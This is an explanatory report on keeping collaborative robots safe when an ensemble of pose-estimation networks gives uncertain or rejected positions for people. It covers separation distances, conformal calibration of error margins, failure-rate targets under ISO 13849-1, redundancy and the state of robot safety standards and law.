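The true share is lower because rejections cluster. An image that makes one keypoint hard to locate often makes several hard to locate, for example when a bench hides the person's legs. But the share cannot be much below 23%, because the ensemble rejected 23.1% of ankles. Even at 23%, stopping for every rejected keypoint would make the robot useless, so the software needs a way to continue when some keypoints are missing.

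### Why alarms come in clusters

Rejections also cluster in time, because whatever caused one image to be rejected is usually still present in the next. In Thumm and colleagues' test, 12.6% of all sequences of three images contained at least one rejected image. For sequences of 50 images, the figure rose only to 16.6%, whereas it would have been about 89% if rejections were independent.

This makes a common remedy for false alarms, waiting for several alarms in a row, much less effective. With a 1% false alarm rate and independent images, three false alarms in a row would occur about once every 11 hours. But if each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the 900 false alarms an hour form about 90 runs with an average length of ten images. Of these runs, 81% last for at least three images, so the robot would stop about 73 times an hour.

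Waiting also delays the response to real errors. Jones and colleagues' software switches controllers only after the variance has exceeded the threshold in eight of the last nine or ten steps, for at least three of the robot arm's seven joints. Eight steps worked best in their tests. With one step, the rule scored 0.67 on all three tasks, the same as flagging every run when half of the runs fail. At 50 steps a second, eight steps take 0.16 seconds. That delay is acceptable when the danger is a dropped vial, but a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 32 cm in that time, and the engineer would have to add this to the safety distance.

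A robot is safer if it waits before speeding up again. Thumm and colleagues' system can reject an image immediately but needs three accepted images in a row before it uses a new motion prediction. At 25 images a second, the robot loses about a tenth of a second of work, and the safety distance does not increase.

Missed errors persist in the same way. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, studied mobile robots that use a large vision-language model to detect hazards such as wet-floor signs. They point out that a hazard that is hard to detect at one moment is likely to be hard to detect at the next, so their risk calculation assumes a lower detection rate than the one measured on single images. It also sets aside a third of the permitted risk for situations in which the model never detects the hazard, however many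 images it processes.

The safety calculation depends on how many observations the robot makes per metre travelled. The model takes 4.1 seconds to process each image. At 1 metre per second, the robot covers 4 metres before the first result arrives, while at 0.2 metres per second it gets four results over the same distance. Slowing down gives the robot more chances to notice a hazard, if its view changes enough between images.

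### How much distance does an uncertain position cost?

Speed and separation monitoring already includes an allowance for measurement errors, so an uncertain position does not always have to cause a stop. Schlosser gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066, the earlier technical specification for this method. The robot must stop if the measured distance to the person is less than the protective separation distance,

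S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Z_r.

The table explains the six terms. The values are invented for a robot that moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then needs 0.3 seconds to brake.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sₕ | How far the person can move before the robot has stopped, at 1.6 m/s for 0.4 s | 0.64 m |
| Sᵣ | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.10 m |
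| Sₛ | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | Allowance for body parts that can come closer before the sensor detects them | 0.20 m |
| Z_d | Largest error in the person's measured position | 0.10 m |
| Z_r | Largest error in the robot's own position | 0.01 m |
| S | Total | 1.20 m |

If the networks disagree and the software raises Z_d from 0.10 to 0.40 m, the total becomes 1.50 m. The robot can ignore this change when a person is 3 m away, but it has to react, possibly by stopping, when the person is 1.4 m away. If someone is close enough to matter for only three minutes of each hour, about 45 of the 900 hourly false alarms can affect the robot.

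Losing one image adds less uncertainty about the person's position than a large disagreement does. At 25 images a second, the next image arrives 0.04 seconds later, and a person moving at 1.6 metres per second can travel only another 0.064 m in that time.

The robot can also slow down to reduce the distance it needs from the person. At half speed, it brakes in half the time and a quarter of the distance. The person's term falls to 0.40 m, the robot's two terms fall to 0.05 and about 0.04 m, and the total with the larger uncertainty is 1.10 m, less than the 1.20 m the robot needed at full speed with the smaller uncertainty. In this example, halving its speed lets the robot tolerate an extra 30 cm of uncertainty about a wrist's position without stopping.

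Sensing uncertainty can add less to the required distance than weak brakes or a slow reaction. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which the required distance grows from 1.90 m to about 2.86 m as conditions get worse. Weaker brakes add 0.70 m, a reaction time 60 milliseconds longer adds about 0.16 m, and the extra sensing uncertainty adds only 0.10 m. An ensemble that takes 60 milliseconds longer than one network could therefore add more distance than it removes.

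Disagreement gives only a minimum error, but the formula needs the largest possible error. Before the software can convert disagreement into Z_d, the engineer has to measure how large the errors were at each level of disagreement, or set the bound with a method such as conformal prediction.

### Does a wider margin work?

Taiwo and Ekechi's experiment shows when a wider margin is worthwhile. They placed simulated stationary robots at points across the scene in real video of pedestrians filmed from above. Each robot had to stop if a person came within 0.5 m. One position estimator used the known geometry of the camera and the ground, with a typical error of 0.59 m in the scene shown in the table. The other estimated distance from the apparent size of the body, with a typical error of 1.72 m. To widen the margin, the software subtracted two standard deviations of its position uncertainty from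 each measured distance.

| Estimator | Margin | Dangerous cases missed | Safe cases with a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera geometry | None | 56.7% | 0.5% |
| Camera geometry | Two standard deviations | 37.9% | 3.3% |
| Body size | None | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Body size | Two standard deviations | 51.5% | 12.5% |

With the better estimator, the margin let the robots catch a third of the dangers they had missed. With the worse one, it let them catch more, but they still missed half of the dangers and stopped in one out of eight safe cases. A margin can compensate for moderate errors without causing too many unnecessary stops, but large errors require a better sensor.

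The margin could not help with people whom the system had not located. The detector found only 43% of the people in this scene, probably because its training photographs rarely show people from above. Missing positions accounted for 33.0 percentage points of the missed dangers with or without the margin. With the better estimator, the system still missed 37.9% of dangers, but only about 5 points of that came from wrong positions.

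A fixed margin with a single shape can also waste space. Du, Kim and Lyu (2026), in *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation*, trained a network to surround obstacles with several small ellipses, each meant to contain 95% of the possible positions. The controller also keeps a larger margin when confidence in the nearby obstacles is low. In a simulated room with a sofa and a chair, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 88% of runs, compared with 76% with a single ellipse and 70% with two ellipses. With two sofas, the rates were 90%, 74% and 86%, respectively.

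Each setting had 50 runs, so the smallest of these differences, between 90% and 86%, amounts to two runs. The new method also changed both the shape of the margin and how it adapts, so it is hard to know how much the adaptation contributed. A person, unlike a sofa, can move, so the margin around them has to grow with the time since the last reliable image. *UCON* (2026) reports that a competing navigation method collided because it left too little room for its unstable perception of moving obstacles.

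### Bridging the gap between results

Schlosser's dissertation describes how a robot can continue safely when a keypoint is late or missing. A safety system must work in hard real time, so every result must arrive within a guaranteed maximum time. Pose estimators are fast on average but give no such guarantee. Even if they did, an ensemble might reject the wrist estimate many times in a row. Schlosser therefore leaves the estimator unchanged and adds a small program that can always supply a safe region for each keypoint.

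The program stores every accepted keypoint as a sphere. Its centre is the estimated position, and its radius r is the upper bound on the error. From the moment t₁ when the camera started to record the image, the person may have moved in any direction, so the radius at a later time t₂ is

r + v (t₂ − t₁),

where v is the highest speed that the safety standard assumes for a person, 2 metres per second for hands. If the estimator delivers nothing, the sphere keeps growing. The robot slows as the sphere approaches and stops if it comes too close.

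When a new position arrives, the program could simply replace the large old sphere with the small new one. The calculated distance would then jump, and so would the speed of a robot that adjusts its speed to the distance. Schlosser avoids this in three steps:

1. The program accepts the new sphere only if it lies completely inside the old one.
2. The new sphere grows as usual, while the old one shrinks and its centre moves towards the centre of the new one. The speeds are set so that the old sphere always contains the new one until their centres meet.
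3. Once the new sphere has grown to the size of the shrinking old one, the program deletes the old one.

The program stores at most two spheres for each keypoint, which limits how long the calculation can take. It joins neighbouring spheres into tapered tubes, for example from the elbow to the wrist, and calculates the shortest distance from these tubes to similar tubes around the robot. Ten tubes for the person and six for the robot give 60 distances, which Schlosser estimates a modern processor would calculate in less than a millisecond.

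In Schlosser's worked case, the error bound for a wrist is 16 cm. Movement since the image was taken adds 17 cm, movement before the next distance calculation adds 4 cm, and the hand beyond the wrist adds 22 cm, for a total radius of 59 cm. At 30 images a second, each missing result adds another 6.67 cm. A single rejected wrist therefore enlarges the radius slightly instead of stopping the robot, which removes most of the problem of images with at least one rejected keypoint. If a wrist stays hidden behind a box for two seconds, the radius grows by 4 metres and the robot will stop.

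The method assumes that no wrong position gets through, but Schlosser's own ensemble lets some through, and the method can then reject correct positions. Suppose the program has accepted a wrist position that is 1 metre off, with a sphere of radius 16 cm around it. The next position is correct, but the program rejects it because it lies outside the old sphere. Ignoring processing delays, the old sphere takes 0.42 seconds to grow as far as the real wrist, and during that time the method does not protect the real wrist from the robot. An engineer could reduce this risk by making the robot stop whenever two spheres for the same keypoint do not overlap, since at least one of them must be wrong.

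The other weakness is that the program needs a first position, so a person the detector has never found has no spheres. Schlosser suggests that conventional safety equipment could protect people, or the robot could stay still, until the program has one accepted position for every keypoint. He calculated the method's performance for an imagined three-dimensional estimator and did not test it on a robot.

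### Using another sensor, view or controller

The robot can fall back on a laser scanner, but the scanner requires about 80 cm more distance than Schlosser's hypothetical camera system when the person's arms are at their sides. If someone is standing within that extra 80 cm when the robot switches, it must stop at once, so switching avoids a stop only when the person is farther away.

By Schlosser's figures, 12 pose results in a row can go missing before the growing spheres use up the camera's advantage if the person's arms are down, but two are enough if an arm is stretched towards the robot. An engineer could run both sensors all the time. The robot would use the less restrictive distance while the pose results are fresh, then rely on the scanner once they are more than about 0.4 seconds old.

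A better viewpoint can reduce the uncertainty. *FRESHR-GSI* (2025) simulated a person walking near a mobile robot and measured the distance between them with a depth camera and an object detector. The average error was 11.3% from the robot's own viewpoint and 5.07% from an observer's, or about 23 cm and 10 cm at 2 metres. An observer usually has a clear view of both the person and the robot, whereas a person can easily walk out of view of the robot's own camera.

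A fixed second camera provides this view immediately. A mobile robot that has to drive to get it would be moving while the person's position is uncertain, so it should first slow to a speed at which it can still maintain the enlarged separation distance.

The robot can also switch to a simpler controller. In Jones and colleagues' SAFE-CHEM system, a rule-based controller finishes the task step by step. It is slower than the networks but does not depend on what they have learned.

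In simulation, the handover raised the success rate in every setting tested. With five networks, the arm picked up an object and placed it correctly in 98.3% of runs, compared with 63.7% without the handover. With 15 networks, its success rate at inserting a vial into a rack rose from 42% to 68%.

For the insertion task, however, the handover did not reduce the rate of accidents such as dropped or badly tilted vials. Sometimes a vial was slightly out of place in the rack but the networks' variance stayed below the threshold, so the backup controller never took over. In other tasks, the switch occasionally came at a bad moment and the backup controller knocked the object over. A backup controller has to be safe from whatever position the robot is in when it takes over.

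The networks in SAFE-CHEM received the object's position as input, so they disagreed about how to move, not about where the object was. Near people, the uncertainty is usually about the person's position. A rule-based controller that avoids people would need that position too, so switching to it would not help. A suitable backup would work without knowing where the person is. For example, it could stop the arm or move it slowly back along a path it has just travelled.

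### What needless stops cost

A robot that stops too often loses the advantage of working without a fence. In an earlier laboratory study with one participant, Taiwo and Ekechi's system missed no dangers but stopped unnecessarily in 65% of images. They later proved that much of this came from the stopping rule, which used only the sideways distance between the person and the robot, as seen by the camera, and ignored depth. This distance is never larger than the true distance, so the rule cannot miss a danger if the positions are accurate. However, it also stops the robot when someone is far behind it in the camera's view.

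Simulated robots using this rule stood still needlessly between 22% and 52% of the time, even when the rule was given the annotated positions of pedestrians, with no estimation errors. An engineer who sees too many stops should therefore test the rule on correct positions before trying to improve the ensemble, because a better ensemble will not help if the stops continue in that test.

Needless stops can also reduce safety. A sudden stop may cause a robot to drop what it is carrying, and someone then has to walk up to it to restart it. Workers who repeatedly see the robot stop with nobody near it learn that the alarm is usually wrong. They may restart the robot without checking, ask for a looser threshold, or switch the alarm off to meet a production target.

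Designers have to plan for this. As Schlosser explains, ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse when they assess a machine's risks, and it is easy to foresee that people will disable an alarm that sounds every few minutes. Locking the threshold setting makes tampering harder but doesn't remove the reason for it. It is better to count the stops during a trial in the real workplace, have someone check the video of each one, and put the system into service only if the people who work beside the robot find the number of unnecessary stops acceptable.

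## Can the risk of a missed error be bounded well enough for a safety standard?

Safety standards limit how often a machine's protective functions may fail dangerously. The usual limit for a robot near people is less than one such failure in a million hours. Schlosser's two-network ensemble accepted wrong positions for 8% of wrists, but this figure can't be compared directly with the limit because most wrong positions are harmless. Either the person is far from the robot or the error is smaller than the safety margin. An engineer therefore has to show how often the remaining errors would endanger someone. The equipment must also keep protecting people when part of it breaks.

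### What a performance level demands

ISO 13849-1 covers the parts of a machine's control system that protect people. It grades each safety function, such as stopping the robot when someone comes too close, at one of five performance levels. According to IDEC, a manufacturer of safety components, each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour (PFH_D). The last column of the table converts each range into years of non-stop operation.

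| Performance level | PFH_D | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The required level depends on how severe an injury could be, how often people enter the danger zone and whether they could avoid the harm. According to Thumm and colleagues, robots that work with people commonly need level d.

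The 2023 edition of the standard also requires a detailed written definition of each safety function. DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1 (July 2023)*, a guide from the German accident insurers, lists what this definition must contain, including the event that triggers the function, the required reaction and the performance level. For the robot, the trigger might be "any part of a person's body is closer than the protective separation distance" and the reaction "stop". A laser scanner is triggered by a physical measurement, but a pose network relies only on what it has learned from photographs about what counts as part of a body, and nobody has written that down in a form an inspector could check.

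Engineers normally calculate PFH_D from the failure rates of hardware such as relays and processors. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems — Part 3* (2026) adds a more precise method for systems with one or two channels (complete paths from sensor to stop signal). It uses Markov models, which list a system's possible states, such as "both channels work" or "one has failed unnoticed", and the rate of each change between them. A trained network has no such failure rate because it doesn't wear out, and how often it makes mistakes depends on what is in front of the camera.

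### How long would a trial have to last?

A manufacturer could instead run robots and count the dangerous failures. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ requires this probability to be at most 0.05, so λT must be at least 3.0. The upper limit of level d is one dangerous failure per million hours, so the test would require three million hours without a dangerous failure, or 342 years for a single robot running continuously.

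A fleet accumulates the required hours faster than a single robot, but 150 robots that each run for 4,000 hours a year still need five years. A single dangerous failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Retraining a network restarts the count unless the manufacturer can show that the old results still apply. Butler and Finelli described this difficulty for life-critical software.

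Counting the failures is also hard. If the networks misplace a worker's hand and the robot doesn't slow down, the safety function has failed even if the worker steps back in time. Injury records would not include such a failure, so the manufacturer needs a second, more accurate measuring system to detect it.

A practical argument has to divide the failure rate into parts that are easier to measure. At 25 images a second, a robot processes 90,000 images an hour. If every error were dangerous, level d would allow about one error per 90 billion images. The engineer can relax this requirement by adding a margin around each estimated position. The engineer then only has to measure how often the true position lies outside the margin and how often this would lead to contact.

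### Turning disagreement into a distance

Conformal prediction can set such a margin. Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, describe the usual version, split conformal prediction, which trains a network on one part of the data and uses another part, the calibration set, to measure its errors. An engineer could apply it to an ensemble in four steps:

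1. Collect calibration cases that none of the networks trained on, for example 999 wrist positions whose true locations are known.
2. Divide the error of the ensemble's average position by the spread between the members. If the average is 6 cm off and the spread is 2 cm, the score is 3.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where n is the number of cases and ε is the permitted share of misses. For 999 cases and a 1% miss rate, this is 1,000 × 0.99, so the engineer takes the 990th score.
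4. For each new image, multiply that score by the new spread. If the 990th score is 4.2, a spread of 3 cm gives a radius of 12.6 cm and a spread of 8 cm gives 33.6 cm.

The new wrist position also has a score, although the robot can't calculate it. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 99% probability of being among the first 990, in which case the true wrist position is inside the radius. This holds even if the errors don't follow a normal distribution or the networks are inaccurate, although inaccurate networks produce a large radius.

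Shared errors also make the radius larger. In the earlier example, three networks placed an elbow at 260, 262 and 264 pixels when it was at 212. The error is 50 pixels and the spread is 1.6, so the score is about 31. If more than 1% of calibration cases score this high, the software has to multiply every spread by at least 31, and an ordinary spread of 3 cm produces a radius of nearly a metre. Engineers can reduce this effect by adding a constant to the spread before dividing the error by it. With a constant of 10 pixels, the elbow's score falls to 4.3. The guarantee still holds if the software adds the same constant to each new spread.

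The method therefore gives the upper bound that disagreement alone cannot, but it needs many calibration cases. For a confidence of 99.99%, the rank is 0.9999(n + 1), which is larger than n unless there are at least 9,999 cases. With fewer, the required score does not exist and the only valid radius is infinite. With exactly 9,999, the engineer must use the largest score, so a single wrongly labelled image can determine the margin for every future image.

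Even 99.99% is low by the standard's measure, because at 90,000 images an hour it leaves an average of nine misses an hour for each keypoint.

### When the new scene is different

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new case and the calibration cases could swap places without changing any probabilities. If cases from one workplace are shuffled and some are drawn for calibration, the remaining cases meet this condition. Cases recorded after the camera is moved to the ceiling do not. The networks may make larger errors on them without disagreeing more. Many new scores would then exceed the 990th calibration score, and the radius would contain the wrist less often than guaranteed, without any sign of this in the calculation.

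Exchangeability is hard to achieve with video, even in a familiar workplace. At 25 images a second, 9,999 images cover less than seven minutes and may show one person doing one task, which gives little evidence about the next person.

Suganda and Hu deal with this by treating each complete movement as a single case. They studied robots that follow one another by camera, and their score is the worst error during the part of the movement that matters. They assume that each new movement comes from the same kind of environment, sensors and controller as the calibration movements. For 99.99% confidence, a company using this approach would need 9,999 separate calibration movements instead of 9,999 images. Changing the robot's controller could make those movements obsolete, because people may move differently around a robot that behaves differently.

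A guarantee that holds on average can also fail much more often for one group. If 90% of cases show people standing and 10% show them crouching, a radius that contains the wrist in 99.9% of the standing cases but only 90.9% of the crouching ones still reaches 99% overall. Suganda and Hu found that their robots' errors were larger near the edge of the camera's view, so they calculated separate bounds for different regions. In simulation, the robots kept their formation more often with these bounds than with a single one. An engineer could do the same for crouching people or for hands near the robot, but each group needs its own full set of calibration cases.

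### A camera system with a calculated failure rate

Thumm and colleagues have developed this argument furthest for people near robots, calculating a PFH_D bound for a complete vision system. They used variances predicted by single networks instead of an ensemble's spread, but the calibration works the same way.

The system estimates 13 joints in each of two camera images. It combines the two estimates into a 3D pose and carries the uncertainty through the calculation. A second network takes the last 50 poses, covering two seconds of movement, and forecasts the next ten, covering 0.4 seconds. The software surrounds each forecast joint with a sphere. The sphere's radius is the predicted standard deviation in the most uncertain direction, multiplied by a calibrated factor. Each joint has its own factor at each of the ten time steps, set for 99.99% confidence. The software then joins the spheres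 into capsules that represent the body parts.

At every control step, a program called SARA shield plans one further step of the intended movement followed by a complete stop. The robot takes the step only if it would stop before any of the capsules could touch it. Otherwise it continues with the last plan that passed the check, which also ends in a stop.

If the gradient-based monitor rejects an image, the software discards the estimated pose and uses the pose it had forecast for that moment. If the second monitor rejects a sequence of poses, or if any of the last three poses did not come from an accepted image, the software keeps using the old forecast, which runs out after at most ten steps. Requiring three accepted images instead of 50 increased the average forecasting error by 1.9%. The calibration did not include reused forecasts, so the 99.99% guarantee does not strictly apply to them.

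The researchers compared these spheres with the motion model in ISO 13855, which assumes that a person can move at 2 metres per second in any direction. They also tested two variations, one with a single factor for all joints and time steps and one without calibration.

| Prediction method | Median volume | Volume exceeded in 5% of cases | Simulated contacts | Upper bound on PFH_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
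| ISO 13855 motion model | 0.686 m³ | 3.244 m³ | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Separate calibrated factors | 0.090 m³ | 0.651 m³ | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One calibrated factor | 0.413 m³ | 6.352 m³ | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| No calibration | 0.011 m³ | 0.174 m³ | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

The main method's median volume was 7.6 times smaller than that of the standard's model, so the robot could keep moving with a person much closer. The main method's PFH_D bound is just inside level d. Without calibration, the bound would allow a dangerous failure every 62 hours, so an engineer can rely very little on a network's own variance. The single factor gave the lowest failure rate, but some of its volumes were so large that the robot would have to stop for people well out of reach.

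### What the calculated rate depends on

The bound is the product of three numbers: how many times an hour the robot checks its plan, the chance that a forecast fails, and the chance that a failed forecast leads to contact. The robot checks its plan every 4 milliseconds, or 900,000 times an hour. The calculated chance that a forecast leaves at least one joint outside its sphere is 1.3%, which would mean about 11,700 failed forecasts an hour. The robot stays within level d only if almost none of these lead to contact.

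Thumm and colleagues estimated that last probability by simulation. They replayed the failed forecasts from their test recordings at random positions and angles within 10 metres of a robot that was picking up and placing objects. Four of 265 billion replays led to a contact that the safety check had not prevented. The stated bound has a confidence of 99.999%, so it is about five times the observed rate.

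In this simulation, the person was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour. If contacts rise in proportion to this time, 2.5 minutes an hour would put the bound outside level d. Someone who reaches into the robot's path for 23 minutes an hour would face a rate about ten times higher, which is level b. Because the figure assumes one work pattern, an engineer with a different one would have to repeat the calculation.

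The placements were also random, but real errors may be most common near the robot, where its arm hides the person's hands and the person is holding parts. The Human3.6M recordings in the test show people moving in a studio without a robot. The 265 billion placements reuse only 436 failed forecasts, all from one test subject, so adding more makes the estimate for those failures more precise but does not test any new kind of failure.

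The guarantee already fell slightly short for that test subject. The researchers had calibrated the system on half of another person's recordings, and 1.6 in 10,000 joint positions fell outside their spheres instead of the intended 1 in 10,000. They had also removed movements faster than 2 metres per second, because the standard assumes that none occur.

In this test, the monitor removed only 2 of the 436 failed forecasts and left the PFH_D bound practically unchanged. The test person moved in the same studio as the people in the training recordings, so there was little unfamiliar for the monitor to detect. But the conformal guarantee relies on the monitor when a scene is unfamiliar, and this experiment does not show whether the monitor would reject dangerous forecasts in a factory.

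In a trial with a real robot arm, the robot stopped in every case tested before the operator could reach it. The trial used a depth camera instead of the two separate cameras in the recordings, so the calculated rate does not apply to it. The complete pipeline took a median of 66 milliseconds on a powerful desktop computer, while a new image arrived every 40 milliseconds. Thumm and colleagues leave to future work both guaranteed response times and the handling of people who enter or leave the workspace.

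They note that a PFH_D below one in a million is necessary for level d but not sufficient, because ISO 13849-1 also requires a suitable architecture, fault diagnosis and measures against common-cause and software faults. They acknowledge that their system, which has one channel and no spare hardware, cannot on its own satisfy a fault-tolerant category such as Category 3, in which a single fault must not disable the safety function.

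### Do several networks count as redundancy?

Replacing the single pose network with three different ones that share a camera and a processor still leaves only one hardware channel. If the camera freezes and keeps sending its last image, all three networks still place the worker in the old position and agree perfectly. A fault in the processor's memory can corrupt all three results, or the program that compares them.

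The engineer can time-stamp each image to detect a frozen camera, and add a second camera and processor to tolerate a broken one. Three copies of the same network on properly separated hardware would protect against hardware faults as well as three different networks would.

Using different networks helps protect against systematic faults, which are design faults that recur whenever the same conditions do. A network that mistakes a door handle for a wrist has such a fault. Under IEC 61508, equipment has a systematic capability, a rating of how thoroughly its development guarded against these faults. An engineer may rate a combination of two elements one step higher than either alone if they have the same rating, are sufficiently independent, and would both have to fail before the safety function does.

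A pair of pose networks would not easily meet a safety standard. Each network would need its own safety rating, which is hard to justify when nobody can review its behaviour line by line. The engineer would also have to show that the two networks err independently, and Schlosser's networks often shared errors.

For hardware, the standard uses a factor β for the share of failures that disable both channels at once, typically 1% to 10% for sensors. If each channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours and β is 2%, common causes disable both about twice in ten million hours, which is within level d. Comparing Schlosser's two networks left 6.1% of keypoints wrong but accepted, against 12.9% wrong for the better network alone, so the equivalent of β is about 47%. This is only an illustration, because IEC 61508 does not intend β for design faults, but it shows why an engineer cannot credit two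 networks with as much risk reduction as two relays.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces ISO/IEC TR 5469 unchanged, mentions comparing keypoints from different networks as a way to eliminate false detections, citing Schlosser and Ledermann. It recommends combining redundancy with diversity, for instance through different development teams, labelling rules, training data, processors and sensors. Schlosser's two networks differed mainly in architecture, so they had few of these kinds of diversity.

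TR 5469 also suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common-cause failures. This is unrealistic for pose networks, since every pair tested so far has shared some errors, and a simulation that found none would probably have left out the difficult scenes. A measured upper limit on the rate of shared errors would be more believable, and the safety case could allow for it.

### Two ways to judge a missed error

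These difficulties reflect a disagreement about what kind of event a missed error is. Safety engineers traditionally divide failures into random hardware failures, which have a rate, and systematic ones, which don't. A wrong estimate of a wrist's position is systematic because the same image produces it again. On this view, the probability of the error depends entirely on which images someone chose for the test, and the proper response is to prevent such faults through written requirements, reviews and controlled development, and to design the machine so that any remaining fault does no harm.

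On the statistical view, even a predictable network makes errors at some rate in a given workplace, because the people in front of the camera vary unpredictably, and that rate is what matters to the workers. Measuring it tests the finished system, which is necessary because a well-documented development process can still produce a network that fails on people in dark overalls. It also makes it possible to compare a camera that sometimes misplaces an arm with a scanner that cannot detect arms at all.

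TR 5469 gives statistics a limited role. It accepts that testing can produce a confidence limit on the error rate of a specific application under specified operating conditions, if the test data are similar enough to those in use. It also recommends that the test data include more of the rare events with serious consequences, in proportion to their risk. An engineer might therefore fill a tenth of the test set with crouching people even if they appear in only one image in a thousand. This measures the error rate for crouching people more precisely, but the engineer must reweight the results to estimate the overall error rate in normal operation.

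A convincing safety case for a pose ensemble would need evidence of both low error rates and separate channels. The separate channels matter because a low error rate on recorded images does not protect anyone when the camera's cable comes loose. Error rates are still needed to show how often the networks in both channels miss the same person. This statistical evidence is currently the weaker part because it comes from so few people and places.

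### Standards and law in December 2026

Existing standards provide no ready way to certify such an ensemble as the only protection. TR 5469 notes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. It is a technical report, so it sets no binding requirements. It sorts AI components into three classes. Class I can follow existing standards, Class II needs additional methods, and Class III has no known methods that would reduce the risk enough. According to the report, deep learning models are more likely to belong to Class II or III.

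Its successor is the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the series is needed because existing standards do not comprehensively cover safety-critical AI, which makes such AI hard for industries to adopt. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute, describes the first part as a set of requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will contain application examples. The comment period on its committee draft closed in April 2026.

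The current standard for industrial robots is the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), treats the robot as an incomplete machine, so whoever installs it still has to make the finished workplace safe. This part does not apply to healthcare robots, household robots or service robots that the public can approach. A pose ensemble on a hospital delivery robot would therefore fall under other rules, even if a factory robot used the same software.

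Humanoid robots are arriving before the standards meant for them. In September 2026, Agility Robotics presented a humanoid designed to work close to people (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects such robots to leave their fenced areas within 18 months and considers the safety standards far from ready. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that standards lag behind the technology.

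ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is meant to fill part of this gap. It was still a committee draft in June 2026. It covers robots that must balance actively and may become unstable without power, and only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. Cutting power to such a robot when its networks disagree is not safe, because the robot could fall on someone nearby.

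China published its first six national standards for humanoids in November 2026, and they take effect on 1 April 2027. As Beijing Daily reported in *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026), they recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people and require at least 95% accuracy in extracting and combining information. The speed limit would help directly by shortening the stopping distance. The accuracy requirement sets a minimum for useful performance but does not show whether the errors in the remaining 5% are dangerous.

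The EU Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly self-evolving through machine learning. It is debatable whether this includes a network whose weights stay fixed after training, so a manufacturer should settle the question with an assessment body before finishing the design.

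The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs such an outside assessment. High-risk systems must have risk management, suitable training data, human oversight and adequate accuracy and robustness, but the Act sets no failure rate comparable to PFH_D. The Act as passed in 2024 would apply these requirements to products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers have to plan from the amended text.

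### What a manufacturer can certify

Certified camera systems avoid the hardest part of the problem, which is recognising people. Pilz's SafetyEYE and Veo's FreeMove both achieved performance level d, and SICK's safeVisionary2, a camera that measures distance from the travel time of light, is certified for level c. All three measure whether something occupies a region of space, so an unusual posture or an unfamiliar pair of gloves affects them much less than it affects a pose network.

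Veo's system also treats space that its sensors cannot see as possibly occupied. The robot therefore slows down for a mechanic hidden behind a pallet, whom a pose estimator would miss. The drawback is that these systems, like laser scanners, also react to carts and boxes.

A manufacturer can combine a certified sensor with an ensemble without asking an inspector to trust the networks. The certified sensor still controls the protective stop, and the ensemble only makes the robot slow down earlier or take a wider path, so that people trigger the stop less often. TR 5469 has a separate usage level for AI that affects how often a safety system has to act, provided the AI's failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. If the networks all predict the same wrong wrist position, the robot may approach faster than it should, but the certified sensor still stops it.

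Under this arrangement, the robot must still keep the certified sensor's separation distance, so it cannot use the shorter distances that make pose estimation attractive. To use them, the manufacturer would have to make the networks part of the safety function, add a second channel, and measure the failure rate on many more people than the single person in Thumm's test.
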